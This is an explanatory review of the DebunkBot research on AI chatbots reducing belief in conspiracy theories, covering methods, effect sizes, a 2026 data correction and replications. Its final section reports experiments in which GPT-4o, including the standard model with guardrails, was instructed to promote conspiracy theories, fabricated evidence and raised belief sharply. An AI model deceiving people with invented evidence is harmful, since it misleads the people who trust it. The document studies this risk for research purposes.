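# The DebunkBot study and what it implies about AI persuasion

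## The experiment, its results and its correction

DebunkBot is a chatbot that argues against whichever conspiracy theory its user believes. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, who study how people form and change beliefs, built it on OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, a large language model (LLM). An LLM is an AI system trained on text that can hold a written conversation. In early 2024 the researchers paid about two thousand American believers in conspiracy theories to chat with the model. Among those who discussed their own theory, confidence in it fell by about 20% on average and had not recovered two months later. The journal *Science* published the study on September 13, 2024. In February 2026 the journal's publisher, the American Association for the Advancement of Science, gave the researchers a prize for it. Four months later *Science* issued an expression of concern, a public notice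 that a paper's reliability is under review, and in September 2026 the researchers released corrected data.

### The view under test

A conspiracy theory explains an event as the secret, malevolent work of powerful people. By some estimates, as many as half of Americans believe at least one. Psychologists have mostly argued that these theories appeal to people because they can give a feeling of control, certainty, safety or being one of the few who know, and can mark membership of a group. Someone who holds a belief for such reasons has a motive to keep it and will tend to dismiss evidence against it, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. If this account is right, facts should have little effect on the belief.

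*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) proposed the simpler explanation that rebuttals fail because they have been too generic. Committed believers often know their subject well and can produce more evidence, much of it wrong or misread, than a sceptic can answer on the spot. Two people who think that the US government let the 9/11 attacks happen may also rely on quite different evidence, and a standard rebuttal may address neither person's reasons. An LLM can draw on a very wide range of information to answer the particular points each person raises. A tailored answer should therefore work if the problem is that nobody has addressed believers' actual reasons, but fail like any other if they believe the theory because they want it to be true.

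### The procedure

Participants came from CloudResearch Connect, an online service whose members take surveys for pay, with quotas to match the US census on age, gender, race and ethnicity. The researchers preregistered both experiments, meaning they filed their plans before collecting data. At the start, each person wrote a few sentences about taking online surveys. An LLM scored the writing for coherence, and a low score ended the session. This kept out automated responses and people unwilling to write.

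In the first experiment, in January 2024, participants first rated 15 well-known conspiracy theories, such as the claim that a film studio staged the moon landings. They then described, in their own words, a theory they found credible and the evidence that had led them to it. One wrote that the evidence pointed to more than one gunshot in the assassination of President John F. Kennedy, and that Vice President Lyndon Johnson, who wanted to be president, had possibly ordered the killing. GPT-4 Turbo condensed each description into a single sentence that stated the theory as fact, without suggesting that it was a conspiracy theory. The participant rated that sentence from 0 (definitely false) through 50 (uncertain) to 100 (definitely true). The theory in the sentence is the participant's focal conspiracy, and the number is the belief rating, on which nearly everything else in the study depends.

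The researchers analysed only people who believed a conspiracy theory. They excluded anyone who named no theory, whose answer the AI classified as something other than a conspiracy theory, who rated their theory below 50, or who said the AI had summarised their answer wrongly. Of the 1,055 people who finished the opening questions in the first experiment, 72.2% remained. All the exclusions were based on answers given before the conversation, so the conversation could not affect who was included.

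Software then randomly assigned 60% of participants to a treatment group, which discussed their focal conspiracy, and 40% to a control group, which discussed the American medical system, firefighters, or whether cats are better than dogs. The pets conversation was a debate, so some control participants also had an AI disagreeing with them. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in age, politics, stubbornness and every other trait, measured or not. Any later gap between them that is too large to be chance must come from the difference in conversations.

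For the treatment group, the researchers wrote a prompt, hidden from participants, that instructed the AI to "very effectively persuade users to stop believing in the conspiracy theory", in simple language and based on the user's own reasoning. The prompt also included the participant's conspiracy theory and belief rating, and the participant's written evidence served as the opening message. The prompt did not forbid false claims, but a fact-checker later judged nearly all of a sample of the AI's claims to be true. Participants knew that they were writing to an AI. The conversation had three rounds and lasted 8.4 minutes on average, and the AI's replies often ran to hundreds of words with headings and lists. Everyone then rated the same sentence again.

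The second experiment, in February and March 2024, repeated the first with a few changes. The researchers dropped the opening list of 15 theories because it might have suggested ideas to participants. They reworded the question about the person's own theory and disabled pasting to stop participants from pasting in answers written by another LLM. They also added questions about what participants intended to do.

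The team also put a version of the chatbot on a public website. *Debunkbot Analysis* (Dollman, 2025) describes a session there about the theory that COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory in Wuhan. The AI was friendly in a customer-service way and somewhat evasive, and it did best when Dollman asked for the single most damaging piece of evidence. Most of the chatbot's messages to visitors were over 400 words long, while most of the visitors' messages were under 50. Among visitors who finished and shared their data, 61% were less certain of their theory afterwards, 23% were unchanged and 17% were more certain. These figures do not measure the conversation's effect, because the visitors had chosen to come, many were probably joking, and the site had no control group to show how ratings drift by themselves.

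### What the ratings showed

In the first experiment, belief in the focal conspiracy fell 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true values that fit the data, was 13.8 to 19.7. In the second experiment, the difference was 12.3 points, with an interval of 10.1 to 14.7. Relative to its starting level, belief fell by 21.4% in the treatment group and 1.0% in the control group in the first experiment, and by 19.4% and 2.9% in the second.

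Some fall in the control group's scores is expected, because a group selected for high scores will include a few people whose scores were unusually high that day. Those people will tend to score lower next time, whatever happens in between. This is called regression to the mean, and subtracting the control group's change from the treatment group's removes it.

Another concern is that participants rated their belief just after writing out their evidence for it, which might have raised or lowered the rating. Costello and colleagues could check this with 303 participants in the first experiment whose focal conspiracy closely resembled one of the 15 theories they had rated before writing anything. Belief in those theories fell 12.0 points more in the treatment group than in the control group, which is less than the 16.8-point difference on the focal rating but still substantial.

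The paper also gives each result as an effect size, *d*, which lets readers compare studies that use different scales:

*d* = (fall in treatment group − fall in control group) / standard deviation of the ratings before the conversation

The standard deviation measures how far scores typically lie from their average. The two experiments gave *d* = 1.15 and *d* = 0.79, and psychologists usually consider anything above 0.8 large. For comparison, the paper cites a meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier studies) of other attempts to reduce conspiracy beliefs, which found an average effect of 0.16 in the closely related unit *g*.

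The comparison somewhat overstates the chatbot's advantage. The researchers admitted only people with ratings of 50 or above, so the first ratings had a small standard deviation, which makes *d* larger. Ratings after the conversation could fall anywhere on the scale. When the same team repeated the procedure in *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), the standard deviation in the main treatment group was 15.6 before the conversation and 24.6 after it. Dividing 16.8 points by the average of those two figures would give a *d* of about 0.84 instead of 1.15. Many of the older studies also had a different aim, such as making people in general more resistant to conspiracy theories. The gap in points is safer to cite than *d*.

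### What a 20% fall means

The 20% in the headlines is a relative fall in the average belief rating. It does not mean that one believer in five gave up the theory, or that ratings dropped by 20 points. Someone who starts at 80 and falls by 20% ends at 64. On the study's scale, 50 means uncertain and 75 means probably true, so this person still believes the theory, but with less confidence. In the first experiment, the treatment group's average fell by 21.4%, from about 84 to about 66.

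The average doesn't show how much individual participants changed, though. In the same group, 27.4% finished below 50, against 2.4% of the control group. The authors describe these participants as having become uncertain, but by the scale's labels they had crossed to the "false" side. If everybody's belief had dropped by exactly a fifth, only people who began below 62.5 would have finished below 50, and with a starting average of 84 there cannot have been very many of them. Probably some participants' belief dropped a lot while many others' hardly changed. The 2026 experiments are consistent with this. Of 1,058 participants in evidence-based conversations who explained their reaction afterwards, 474 had not lowered their rating at all.

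"A 20% reduction" and "about a quarter stopped believing" both describe the first experiment, but they leave very different impressions. Readers who hear only the percentage may think that everyone's belief weakened slightly and by a similar amount, while those who hear only the second description may forget that most treated participants still leaned towards their theory at the end.

### Two months later, and beyond the one theory

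Persuasion in experiments often fades within days or weeks, so the researchers asked participants in the first experiment for the same ratings again after 10 days and after two months. In the treatment group, average belief in the focal conspiracy differed from its level just after the conversation by 0.63 points at 10 days and by 0.03 points at two months. Neither difference was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone could easily produce it. The confidence interval at two months extended only about 2.3 points either way, so the data are compatible with a slight rebound in belief but hardly with a large one.

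Dropout may have skewed the follow-up results if people whose beliefs had changed were more likely to stay. About 16% of participants were missing at 10 days and about 32% at two months, with almost the same rates in both groups. The researchers reran the analysis on the pessimistic assumption that absent participants had gone straight back to their original belief, and the effect was still 12.7 points. But they assumed that 14% were absent, which is close to the dropout at 10 days and less than half of the dropout at two months, so the check seems to support the 10-day result better than the two-month one. The second experiment had no follow-up, so the durability claim rests on 529 people who answered a survey in the spring of 2024.

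The effect was smaller among people who considered the theory more important. Participants rated how important the theory was to their understanding of the world, from 0 to 8. Among those who chose "extremely important", the treatment lowered belief by 5.8 points more than the control conversation did, with an interval from 0.3 to 11.4, so the effect could be almost zero or nearly as large as everyone else's. People in the top tenth for general conspiracy belief, who endorsed virtually all of the 15 theories on the opening list, showed an effect of 9.1 points. The treatment significantly lowered belief in all but one of the 12 most common kinds of theory, including two politically charged ones, fraud in the 2020 presidential election (10.6 points) and the COVID-19 pandemic (11.8 points). Costello and colleagues note that members of conspiracy groups, or people who would never take a paid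 survey, might respond differently.

The conversations also modestly reduced belief in theories that nobody had discussed. The researchers excluded any of the 15 listed theories that overlapped with a person's focal conspiracy and averaged the belief ratings for the rest. This average fell by 3.1 points in the treatment group and rose by 1.6 in the control group. Participants had never believed many of these theories, so their ratings had little room to fall. On the theories that participants had rated above 50 at the start, the treatment group dropped 9.4 points and the control group 3.3. The control group's drop is again regression to the mean, so the 9.4 points alone would overstate the effect of the conversations. Two months later, the groups still differed by 5.3 points.

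There is less evidence about behaviour. In the second experiment, treated participants said they were more likely to ignore or unfollow social media accounts that promote their focal conspiracy (by 0.39 standard deviations) and more willing to ignore or argue with people who believe it (by 0.42). Their willingness to join a protest in support of the theory fell slightly, but the change was not significant, and few had wanted to protest initially.

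These are intentions, which people can state without acting on them. The researchers also tried to record an action. They had GPT-4 Turbo write a petition against each person's theory and asked the person to sign it, but many of the petitions didn't oppose the theory. For instance, a participant who thought the government was hiding aliens got a petition for more government transparency about aliens. Outside raters checked 404 of the petitions and judged that only about half opposed the theory in question, so the researchers dropped the measure. All the study's remaining outcomes are based on what participants reported in surveys.

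### The correction

In June 2026 *Science* published an expression of concern about the paper. Meagan Phelan, communications director for the *Science* journals, summarised the notice in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. According to Phelan, the authors had learned that others could not easily reproduce some of the published values from the public dataset. They investigated and found that the analysis code had not applied the screening criteria as the manuscript described, and that an error in merging code had added extra rows to the published data file. They gave *Science* a corrected analysis that started from the raw data, and said its results matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. The journal was still evaluating that claim when it published the notice.

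Phelan did not list the screening inconsistencies, but the accepted manuscript contains at least one mismatch. It says that 1,190 people started the first experiment and that the following were excluded: 70 for poor writing, 13 for failed attention checks, 86 who left early, 157 who named no real conspiracy theory, 56 who rated theirs below 50 and 55 whose theories the AI summarised wrongly. Those exclusions leave 753 people, but the manuscript reports 774 in the analysis.

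Costello declined to discuss details during the review, but he predicted that no finding or conclusion would change, according to *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, a report by the news site Retraction Watch, which follows corrections in science. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told the site that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments of their own at Dartmouth College. He also argued that journals should rerun authors' data and code before accepting a paper, a check that might well have caught these faults in 2024.

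On September 29, 2026, Costello, Pennycook and Rand posted what they call the final corrected tables to *Data from*, the public archive they opened in 2024. After screening, the first experiment now has 748 participants and the second has 1,346, for a total of 2,094. The primary analyses use the 2,044 who rated their belief both before and after the conversation, which is 146 fewer (about 7%) than the 2,190 counted in the 2024 abstract. Because 146 is a net figure, more people may have been removed and others added, so the change in sample size alone can't show whether the effect held. The revised abstract still reports that the conversations reduced belief by about 20%, and that the effect lasted two months, reached firmly held beliefs and spread to other theories.

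The correction also keeps the original code's basic regression and computes the margins of error under simpler assumptions than the manuscript described. This can change the width of a confidence interval but not the estimate at its centre. The data come with a separate package of code, corrected figures and replacement supplementary materials. The archive's description gives the new sample sizes but no new effect estimates, so 16.8 and 12.3 points are still the 2024 figures.

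*Just the Facts*, published by Costello and colleagues in November 2026, gives one indirect sign of how much the results might move. It reanalysed both experiments to study the role of trust in AI. For a participant with average trust, it estimated effects of 17.0 points in the first experiment and 12.8 in the second. These are not the corrected estimates, because the samples of 753 and 1,302 people differ from the corrected ones, but selecting differently from the same data shifted the results by half a point at most. A new control-group experiment in the same paper, with the newer model GPT-5.2, produced a gap of about 13 points.

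## Why the conversations change minds, and how widely the effect holds

The 2024 experiments showed that talking with the chatbot about a conspiracy theory lowers belief in it more than talking about cats and dogs does, but not which part of the conversation was responsible. The AI supplied evidence, but it was also polite, seemed impartial and could respond to what people said, and any of these might have changed their minds.

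### Four explanations

The researchers' own explanation is that the evidence did it, because it answered each believer's particular reasons.

Another possibility is that people deferred to the AI. The 2024 study's instructions presented it as neutral, and people may regard a machine as better informed and less political than a human opponent.

The conversational format might also matter. A private exchange with a patient partner may make people less defensive, or several rounds of long, fluent replies may wear down their objections.

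The fall in belief might also be partly an artefact of how the researchers measured it. Participants gave their first rating just after writing out their evidence, and the sentence they rated often included some of that evidence. Someone who conceded that one piece of evidence was wrong could lower their rating while still believing the theory.

If the evidence is what changes people's minds, a person with the same facts might do as well as the AI, but if people defer to machines, an AI has an influence that human debaters lack.

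### Removing one possible cause at a time

Costello and colleagues tested these explanations in *Just the Facts* with two experiments on American believers. The first, with 1,290 people and a GPT-4 model, compared a close copy of the 2024 conversation (the baseline) with seven versions that each changed one feature. The second, with 903 people and the newer GPT-5.2, compared the baseline with a single tailored message and with a control conversation on an unrelated topic.

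| Version | What changed | Average fall in belief rating (points) |
|---|---|---|
| **First experiment** | | |
| Baseline | Nothing | 10.9 |
| No facts | AI had to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument | 3.8 |
| Inform only | AI had to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Shorter replies | AI had to be as brief as possible | 13.8 |
| Disclosed aim | Participants knew the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
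| Debate | Instructions presented the exchange as a debate | 11.9 |
| Plainer statement | The rated sentence left out the participant's evidence | 13.3 |
| Earlier rating | Participants rated their belief before setting out their evidence | 10.3 |
| **Second experiment** | | |
| Baseline | Nothing | 14.6 |
| Single message | One tailored message, no conversation | 11.8 |
| Control | Unrelated topic | 1.4 |

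Only the no-facts version did much worse than the baseline. Its AI still told people that their theory was false, but it argued with analogies, stories and appeals to feeling. In 91% of its opening messages, it asked participants to think about the people affected by the events, such as the victims of 9/11. It averaged fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

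The most useful comparison in the paper is with the inform-only AI, which kept the factual content but did much less to build rapport. Another LLM, GPT-4o, rated the AI's opening messages for persuasion strategies, and the inform-only AI scored 1.4 standard deviations below the baseline AI on rapport-building. Even so, there was no detectable difference in how far belief fell. The no-facts AI scored about the same as the baseline on rapport-building, but belief fell only about a third as far.

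The no-facts instruction removed specific evidence, citations and logical argument all at once, so we can't tell from the experiment which of them matters most. But the AI didn't need to give people so much information. Shorter replies cut its side of the conversation from 1,226 words to 588, and the number of factual claims by about a third, without weakening the effect.

The similar results for the other versions are less precise than they look in the table. The first experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points or more, which is over half of the baseline effect. Disclosing the AI's aim might therefore reduce the effect by a few points, and friendliness might increase it by a few. Every version except the one with no facts very likely kept at least half of the baseline effect (a probability of at least 97% for each). The single message kept an estimated 79% of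 it, with a plausible range from 58% to just over 100%. Conversation may therefore add something, but most of the effect doesn't depend on it.

The fall in belief is unlikely to be an artifact of how it was measured. Belief fell by about as much when participants gave their rating before describing their evidence, and also when the statement they rated left that evidence out. Belief fell only slightly in the control group, so regression to the mean can explain little of the change.

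People who said they had met many counterarguments before were moved about as much as everyone else, which complicates the simplest version of the evidence explanation, that believers have just never heard the other side. Those who had found the earlier counterarguments weak were moved somewhat less. Costello and colleagues suggest that the quality and fit of the evidence matter more than the amount, but they did not vary either one directly.

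### Does it matter that the speaker is a machine?

The conversations had a larger effect on people who trusted AI more. When Costello and colleagues pooled the second experiment with the two from 2024, each extra point of trust on a seven-point scale was associated with an effect about 2 points larger. But people whose trust was well below average still lowered their ratings by 10.7 points more than the control group.

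A more direct test is to change what people believe about the speaker. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, had 955 people discuss either a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief with an AI. They told some participants they were talking with an AI and others that it was an expert, and varied whether the AI wrote in a human-like tone. Neither change made a significant difference. Dolan (2025), in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, an article for the news site PsyPost, reports that belief fell by about 12 points for conspiracy theories and 6 for the other beliefs after only two rounds with GPT-4o.

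The disguise only partly worked, however. When the researchers later asked people in the "expert" group to describe their partner, 45% described a human and 21% mentioned that it might have been an AI. If many participants doubted the label, the experiment could have missed a real difference between human and machine.

Another experiment did find a difference between the AI and human labels. *Chatbots Reduce Health-Related Conspiracy Beliefs* reports on 554 people, most of whom discussed a COVID-19 conspiracy theory they believed. Belief fell by 7.1 points when their chat partner was labeled as AI and by 12.9 when it was labeled as human, and it barely changed in the control group. Participants also rated the supposed human as more neutral than the AI, contrary to the assumption behind the deference explanation. The researchers used an additional prompt to rewrite messages to pass as human,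 with small grammatical errors and no compliments, so the wording may have changed along with the label.

The two studies disagree about whether a human label helps. Neither gives any sign that the method works because people defer to a machine.

### Are participants just being obliging?

Survey-takers sometimes guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. A participant who has just spent several minutes talking to an AI set up to change their mind could easily guess the aim, and the control conversation about pets creates no similar pressure.

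The no-facts version is probably the best evidence against this worry. Its AI openly tried to persuade participants that the theory was false, so they had much the same hint about what the researchers wanted, yet their ratings fell by only 3.8 points. Telling people about the AI's aim in advance should also have increased the effect if they were trying to please the researchers, but it didn't.

*Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, includes a comparison that helps estimate how much of the fall in belief comes from participants trying to be obliging. The Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, published the study. Some participants only read a statement that experts regarded their belief as a dangerous conspiracy theory, with no counterarguments. Their belief ratings fell about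 4 points more than the control group's, compared with 13.1 points more for participants who had the debunking conversation. Reading a statement takes less effort than arguing with a chatbot, so it may create less pressure to give way. Even so, obligingness seems unlikely to explain more than a small part of the fall.

### Other theories, other models

Several studies have applied the method to theories that might be harder to shift. Antisemitic theories are centuries old and tied to prejudice, and an AI has little evidence to offer against theories about breaking news while the facts are still coming out. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested the method within days of the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 and of the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025.

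| Theories about | Believers | AI model | Fall compared with control (points) | Later survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jews (Rabb and colleagues) | 1,224 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.1 | After about 38 days, roughly half the effect on the same belief remained |
| The attempt on Trump's life (Costello and colleagues) | 472 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.0 | After two months, less suspicion about a second attempt |
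| Kirk's killing (Costello and colleagues) | 1,042 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5 | After about a month, no effect on beliefs about a church shooting |

The effect on belief in antisemitic theories was close to the 2024 figures, using a different company's model, but it was less durable. The treated group's average belief rating was 82.3 before the conversation, 67.4 just after it and 70.3 at the follow-up. Only about half of the difference between the groups remained at the follow-up because belief in the control group had also drifted down. The conversations didn't change how favourably participants in general viewed Jews, but among the 266 who began with an unfavourable view, favourability rose by 7.3 points more than in the control group.

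The effects for the two news events are only about half as large as in the 2024 study, probably in part because the news-event experiments defined believers more loosely. The 2024 study required a rating of at least 50, but the news-event experiments also included people whose written answers an LLM classed as "maybe" conspiratorial. Average starting belief across the questions was in the low to middle 60s, roughly 20 points lower than in 2024. In the Kirk experiment, people who started 20 points higher showed an effect about 3 points larger. That would explain only part of the gap, and the Trump experiment showed no such pattern.

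Ordinary variation between samples may account for some of the rest. The same team ran nearly the same procedure three times and got different results. The baseline conversation lowered ratings by 10.9 and 14.6 points in the two *Just the Facts* experiments, and by about 18 in the first 2024 experiment. A gap of a few points between studies of different theories is therefore weak evidence of which theory is harder to debunk.

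The shortage of evidence may matter too, and the AI adapted to it. When discussing the attempt on Trump's life, it relied less on facts and logic than it did with older theories, and more on urging caution while little was known, asking questions and recommending credible sources. The effect was still about as large as in the Kirk experiment, where the AI had more facts to use, which is hard to explain by facts alone. Costello and colleagues suggest that beliefs only a few days old were not yet firmly held, and that believers had little evidence of their own to defend. Because the events were so recent, the AI also made errors, wrongly telling people in 34 conversations that Kirk had not been murdered.

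Some participants in these experiments read a fact sheet with 15 fact-checked, sourced points about the event instead of talking to the AI. The conversation lowered belief in the theory participants had described by 5.6 points more than the fact sheet did in the Trump experiment, and by 6.5 points more in the Kirk experiment. The fact sheet lowered that belief by only about one point compared with the control. It did better on a general question about whether there had been a cover-up of the attempt on Trump's life, where its effect was about half that of the conversation.

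Accurate information seems to persuade much more when it addresses the reader's own reasons, as even the single message in *Just the Facts* did. The study of antisemitic theories suggests that a standard rebuttal would often miss those reasons because they vary so much from person to person. Among believers in the "Great Replacement", which holds that Jews are scheming to replace white Christians, 60% of the supporting claims were each made by only one participant.

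The follow-up surveys for the two news events covered other events and theories, so they can't show whether the original effect lasted. It is also uncertain whether the effect spread to other beliefs. People who had discussed the first attempt on Trump's life had about half the odds of thinking that the truth about the second attempt would stay hidden. After the Kirk experiment, treated participants scored 3.3 points lower on a set of general conspiracy beliefs, but the difference fell to 2.3 points and was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for who had returned to the survey.

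### Election fraud, and chatbots that only ask questions

Two studies of the claim that fraud decided the 2020 presidential election reached opposite results. In one, published in *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of election fraud. Conversations with an AI reduced their confidence in those claims more than either a control conversation or a plain statement that the claim was wrong. Arguments tailored to people's values worked no better than arguments tailored to their information. The strongest believers changed most, although regression to the mean may explain part of that.

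In a University of Maryland master's thesis, *Reducing Conspiratorial Belief in 2020 Election Fraud Using ChatGPT*, Conway (2025) found almost no change. Fifteen Trump supporters discussed election fraud with the AI, and ten other people discussed music. Average confidence in the fraud claim went from 81.7 to 81.9. With so few people and such varied scores, the true average change could plausibly lie anywhere between a fall of 8 points and a rise of 8. The 2024 study's estimate for election fraud, a fall of 10.6 points, is slightly outside that range, so chance may not fully explain the difference between the two studies.

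A better explanation is that the chatbot presented few facts. Conway designed it to encourage reflection without directly challenging people's beliefs, and several participants noticed the lack of evidence. "AI only asked me questions," one wrote. "AI never gave me any facts". In practice, this chatbot was closer to the no-facts version than to the original DebunkBot. Conway takes the result as a sign that beliefs tied to political identity resist rebuttal, but a conversation with so little rebuttal is a weak test of that idea.

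Meyer, Enders and colleagues (2024), in *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks*, tested a chatbot designed to present no facts. It asked people for their reasons and then for their doubts, following street epistemology, a way of talking about beliefs in which one person asks how the other came to hold them and doesn't argue. Belief fell afterwards, but not significantly more than among people who simply wrote down their reasons or doubts without a chatbot.

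That study had no group without a task, and the researchers had selected people who agreed with a statement, so some or all of the fall in agreement may be regression to the mean. Agreement with everyday claims about food fell by a similar amount after a writing task. A general drift in ratings would produce the same pattern. The study therefore doesn't contradict the larger effects found elsewhere, and if anything it supports the view that asking questions without supplying evidence achieves little.

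The original team was involved in all the larger positive results in this section except the COVID-19 experiment, which used prompts adapted from the team's. This makes the two Dartmouth reproductions that Brendan Nyhan described to Retraction Watch more important. His remark supports the view that researchers outside the original group can reproduce the effect, but it doesn't support any particular effect size.

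### Who takes part

The participants were nearly all American adults who take online surveys. In *Just the Facts*, 56% had a university degree, compared with 36% of American adults aged 25 and over, and they were less religious than Americans overall. Participants signed up without knowing that the study concerned conspiracy theories, so the samples are not limited to people who enjoy debating them. The results might also differ in other cultures because the AI learned mostly from Western, English-language text, as Dolan notes of the human-or-AI experiment.

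The most committed believers usually changed their minds less. In the antisemitism study, the effect was weaker among the quarter of participants who most strongly endorsed antisemitic theories. The street epistemology chatbot had no significant effect on the third of people most prone to conspiracy thinking. *Just the Facts* found that belief fell by 9.8 points relative to the control among people who considered their theory very important, and by 14.7 points among everyone else, although chance could explain the difference between the two groups. Belief still fell by 7.3 points among people whose friends and family mostly shared it.

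All these figures describe people who agreed to talk. Even among paid participants, some left when the AI began to argue with them. In the experiment on the assassination attempt on Trump, 32 people quit the debunking conversation, 3 quit the conversation about pets and nobody quit the fact sheet. The researchers counted those who left as unchanged, so the dropouts did not inflate the average. Outside a survey, believers are not paid to start or finish the conversation.

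Rabb and colleagues call this the central obstacle to using the method widely. They suggest building debunking chatbots into search engines and social media, advertising them, or asking people believers trust to recommend them. They also warn that believers may see the chatbot as part of the conspiracy, and propose being open about its purpose. The results in *Just the Facts* when the chatbot's aim was disclosed suggest that openness need not eliminate the effect, at least among people who have already agreed to take part.

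## Whether the method works as well for false claims

Costello, Pennycook and Rand were hopeful about their 2024 results. They reasoned that if many believers will reconsider once somebody answers their actual reasons, then accurate information can still persuade people, and an AI can tailor it to millions of them at little cost. They proposed that search engines answer conspiracy-related queries with an AI summary that fits the query and invites a response. AI accounts on social media could also reply to people who share false theories, which could help both the poster and anyone reading along. According to Walsh's *MIT study*, an article from MIT's business school, Rand also suggested posting invitations on forums such as Reddit, perhaps as a dare to out-argue the AI. He hoped that AI could become "a part of the solution instead of the problem".

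DebunkBot is already being used on a small scale. Teachers have used it in lessons on critical thinking, as Bittel reports in *DebunkBot Uses AI to Make Belief In Conspiracy Theories Crumble*. Costello also recommends it to people who want to find blind spots in their thinking or need a mediator in an argument.

In their 2024 paper, the researchers warned that without guardrails (training or rules that make a model refuse or limit harmful requests), the same kind of AI might talk people into false beliefs. It might even do this better, since lies can be more compelling than facts. The researchers left open whether truth has an advantage. John Kerr, a public health researcher at the University of Otago, raised the same worry in Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a collection of comments from outside experts. He called the result "very much a double-edged sword" and asked what would happen if somebody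 told the chatbot to promote conspiracy theories instead.

The hopeful view of AI persuasion depends heavily on whether the method works as well for false claims. If true claims are much easier to argue for, persuasive AI will tend to leave people better informed even if some operators are dishonest. Otherwise, its effect will depend mostly on what operators want people to believe.

### Two clues from 2024

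The first evidence was the accuracy of the AI's claims. A professional fact-checker examined all 128 claims in example conversations from the 11 main groups of theories, rated 127 true, one misleading and none false, and found no liberal or conservative slant. The sample is small enough that even an error rate of 1% could easily have produced no false claims. More importantly, this AI was arguing for conclusions that were nearly always true, so its accuracy can't show how persuasive it would be when arguing for a false one.

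The second piece of evidence came from participants who had described a real conspiracy, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret programme of mind-control experiments. They made up 1.2% of cases, which would be about 26 people in the full 2024 sample. Their belief rose by an estimated 6.5 points relative to the control group, but the confidence interval ran from a fall of 39 points to a rise of 52. In a group this small, one or two large changes in rating can move the average a lot. The data are compatible with the AI having no effect on belief in real conspiracies, and also with it reducing that belief more than twice as much as it reduced belief in false ones.

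Costello and colleagues also compared these people directly with everyone else and found a significant difference of 20.6 points, with an interval from 8 to 33. This estimate is much more precise than the one for the small group itself, which is strange. The two calculations were probably based on different assumptions about how much ratings vary. The AI may also have agreed with people whose theory was true. If so, the result would show only that GPT-4 Turbo tended not to deny well-known facts, not how people respond to an AI that does deny them.

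### An AI with instructions to mislead

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this question directly in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. The team included Pennycook, Rand and researchers from FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation. They released three experiments in January 2026 under the title *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* and added a fourth in July, for a total of 3,996 American participants.

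Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and only those with a belief rating between 25 and 75 could continue. The researchers then randomly assigned them to an AI that argued against the theory ("debunking") or for it ("bunking"). Starting with uncertain people made the comparison fair, because if the AI had debunked theories for believers and promoted them to sceptics, any difference in its success might have come from differences between the two groups. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true. The experiments had no control group, because belief had barely changed in the control groups of earlier experiments.

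The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o without its safeguards, and the instructions allowed it to invent evidence. Bunking, or arguing for the theory, raised belief by 13.6 points, and debunking lowered it by 12.1. The difference was not statistically significant, and the confidence interval allows an average advantage for debunking of at most about 1 point. The second experiment used the standard GPT-4o and had similar results. Bunking raised belief by 11.9 points and debunking lowered it by 12.9. The model's guardrails had no visible effect, and it tried to promote the theory in 97% of bunking conversations.

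One participant in the second experiment thought the government might be spreading chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour, and rated their belief at 49. GPT-4o endorsed the idea and supplied fabricated evidence. By the end, the participant rated their belief at 99 and was writing about standing up to people in power.

Participants also liked the bunking AI better. In the first experiment, they rated its arguments as stronger than the debunking AI's (4.11 against 3.84 out of 5) and said it gave them more new information. They also found it more collaborative and no more biased, and their trust in AI rose slightly more after talking to it. Costello and colleagues suggest this may be because participants had picked theories they found partly credible, so the bunking AI was arguing for their side.

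More encouragingly, debunking produced more big changes. In the first experiment, 16% of people who talked to the debunking AI moved at least 40 points towards its position, compared with 7% for the bunking AI. Costello and colleagues think truth may have an advantage when people change their minds a lot. But some of the gap may come from the scale. The average starting rating was 55, and the bunking AI could raise a rating by 40 points only if it started at 60 or below, while the debunking AI could lower any rating of 40 or above by that much.

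Corrections also worked. After a bunking conversation, participants learned that the AI might have used false information, and then talked with a second AI that rebutted the first one's false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its original level. The rating of the participant who believed in chemical spraying dropped from 99 to 10. Conditions were close to ideal, since the correction came within minutes and the second AI had the whole transcript. Outside an experiment, someone a chatbot has misled may never be corrected. For ethical reasons the researchers corrected everyone immediately, so nobody knows how long the false beliefs would have lasted.

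It is also unclear how well the result applies to people who are more confident in their views. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had an AI argue for right or wrong answers to questions about subjects such as physics and probability. When participants had little confidence in their own answers, the AI persuaded them to accept a false answer 82% of the time and a true one 76% of the time, a difference that chance could explain. On the first question participants discussed, where they were usually very confident, it succeeded 84% of the time with true answers and 57% with false ones. People who know something about a subject probably have more to check the AI's claims against. The bunking experiments recruited people who were unsure, the group with whom true claims seem least likely to have an advantage.

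Jones and colleagues also compared AI with human persuaders. People succeeded 65% of the time when arguing for a true answer and 33% of the time when arguing for a false one. GPT-5 succeeded 78% and 63% of the time, respectively. Arguing for something false may therefore reduce the AI's success rate less than a person's, although the experiment was too small to establish that.

### Allowing only true claims

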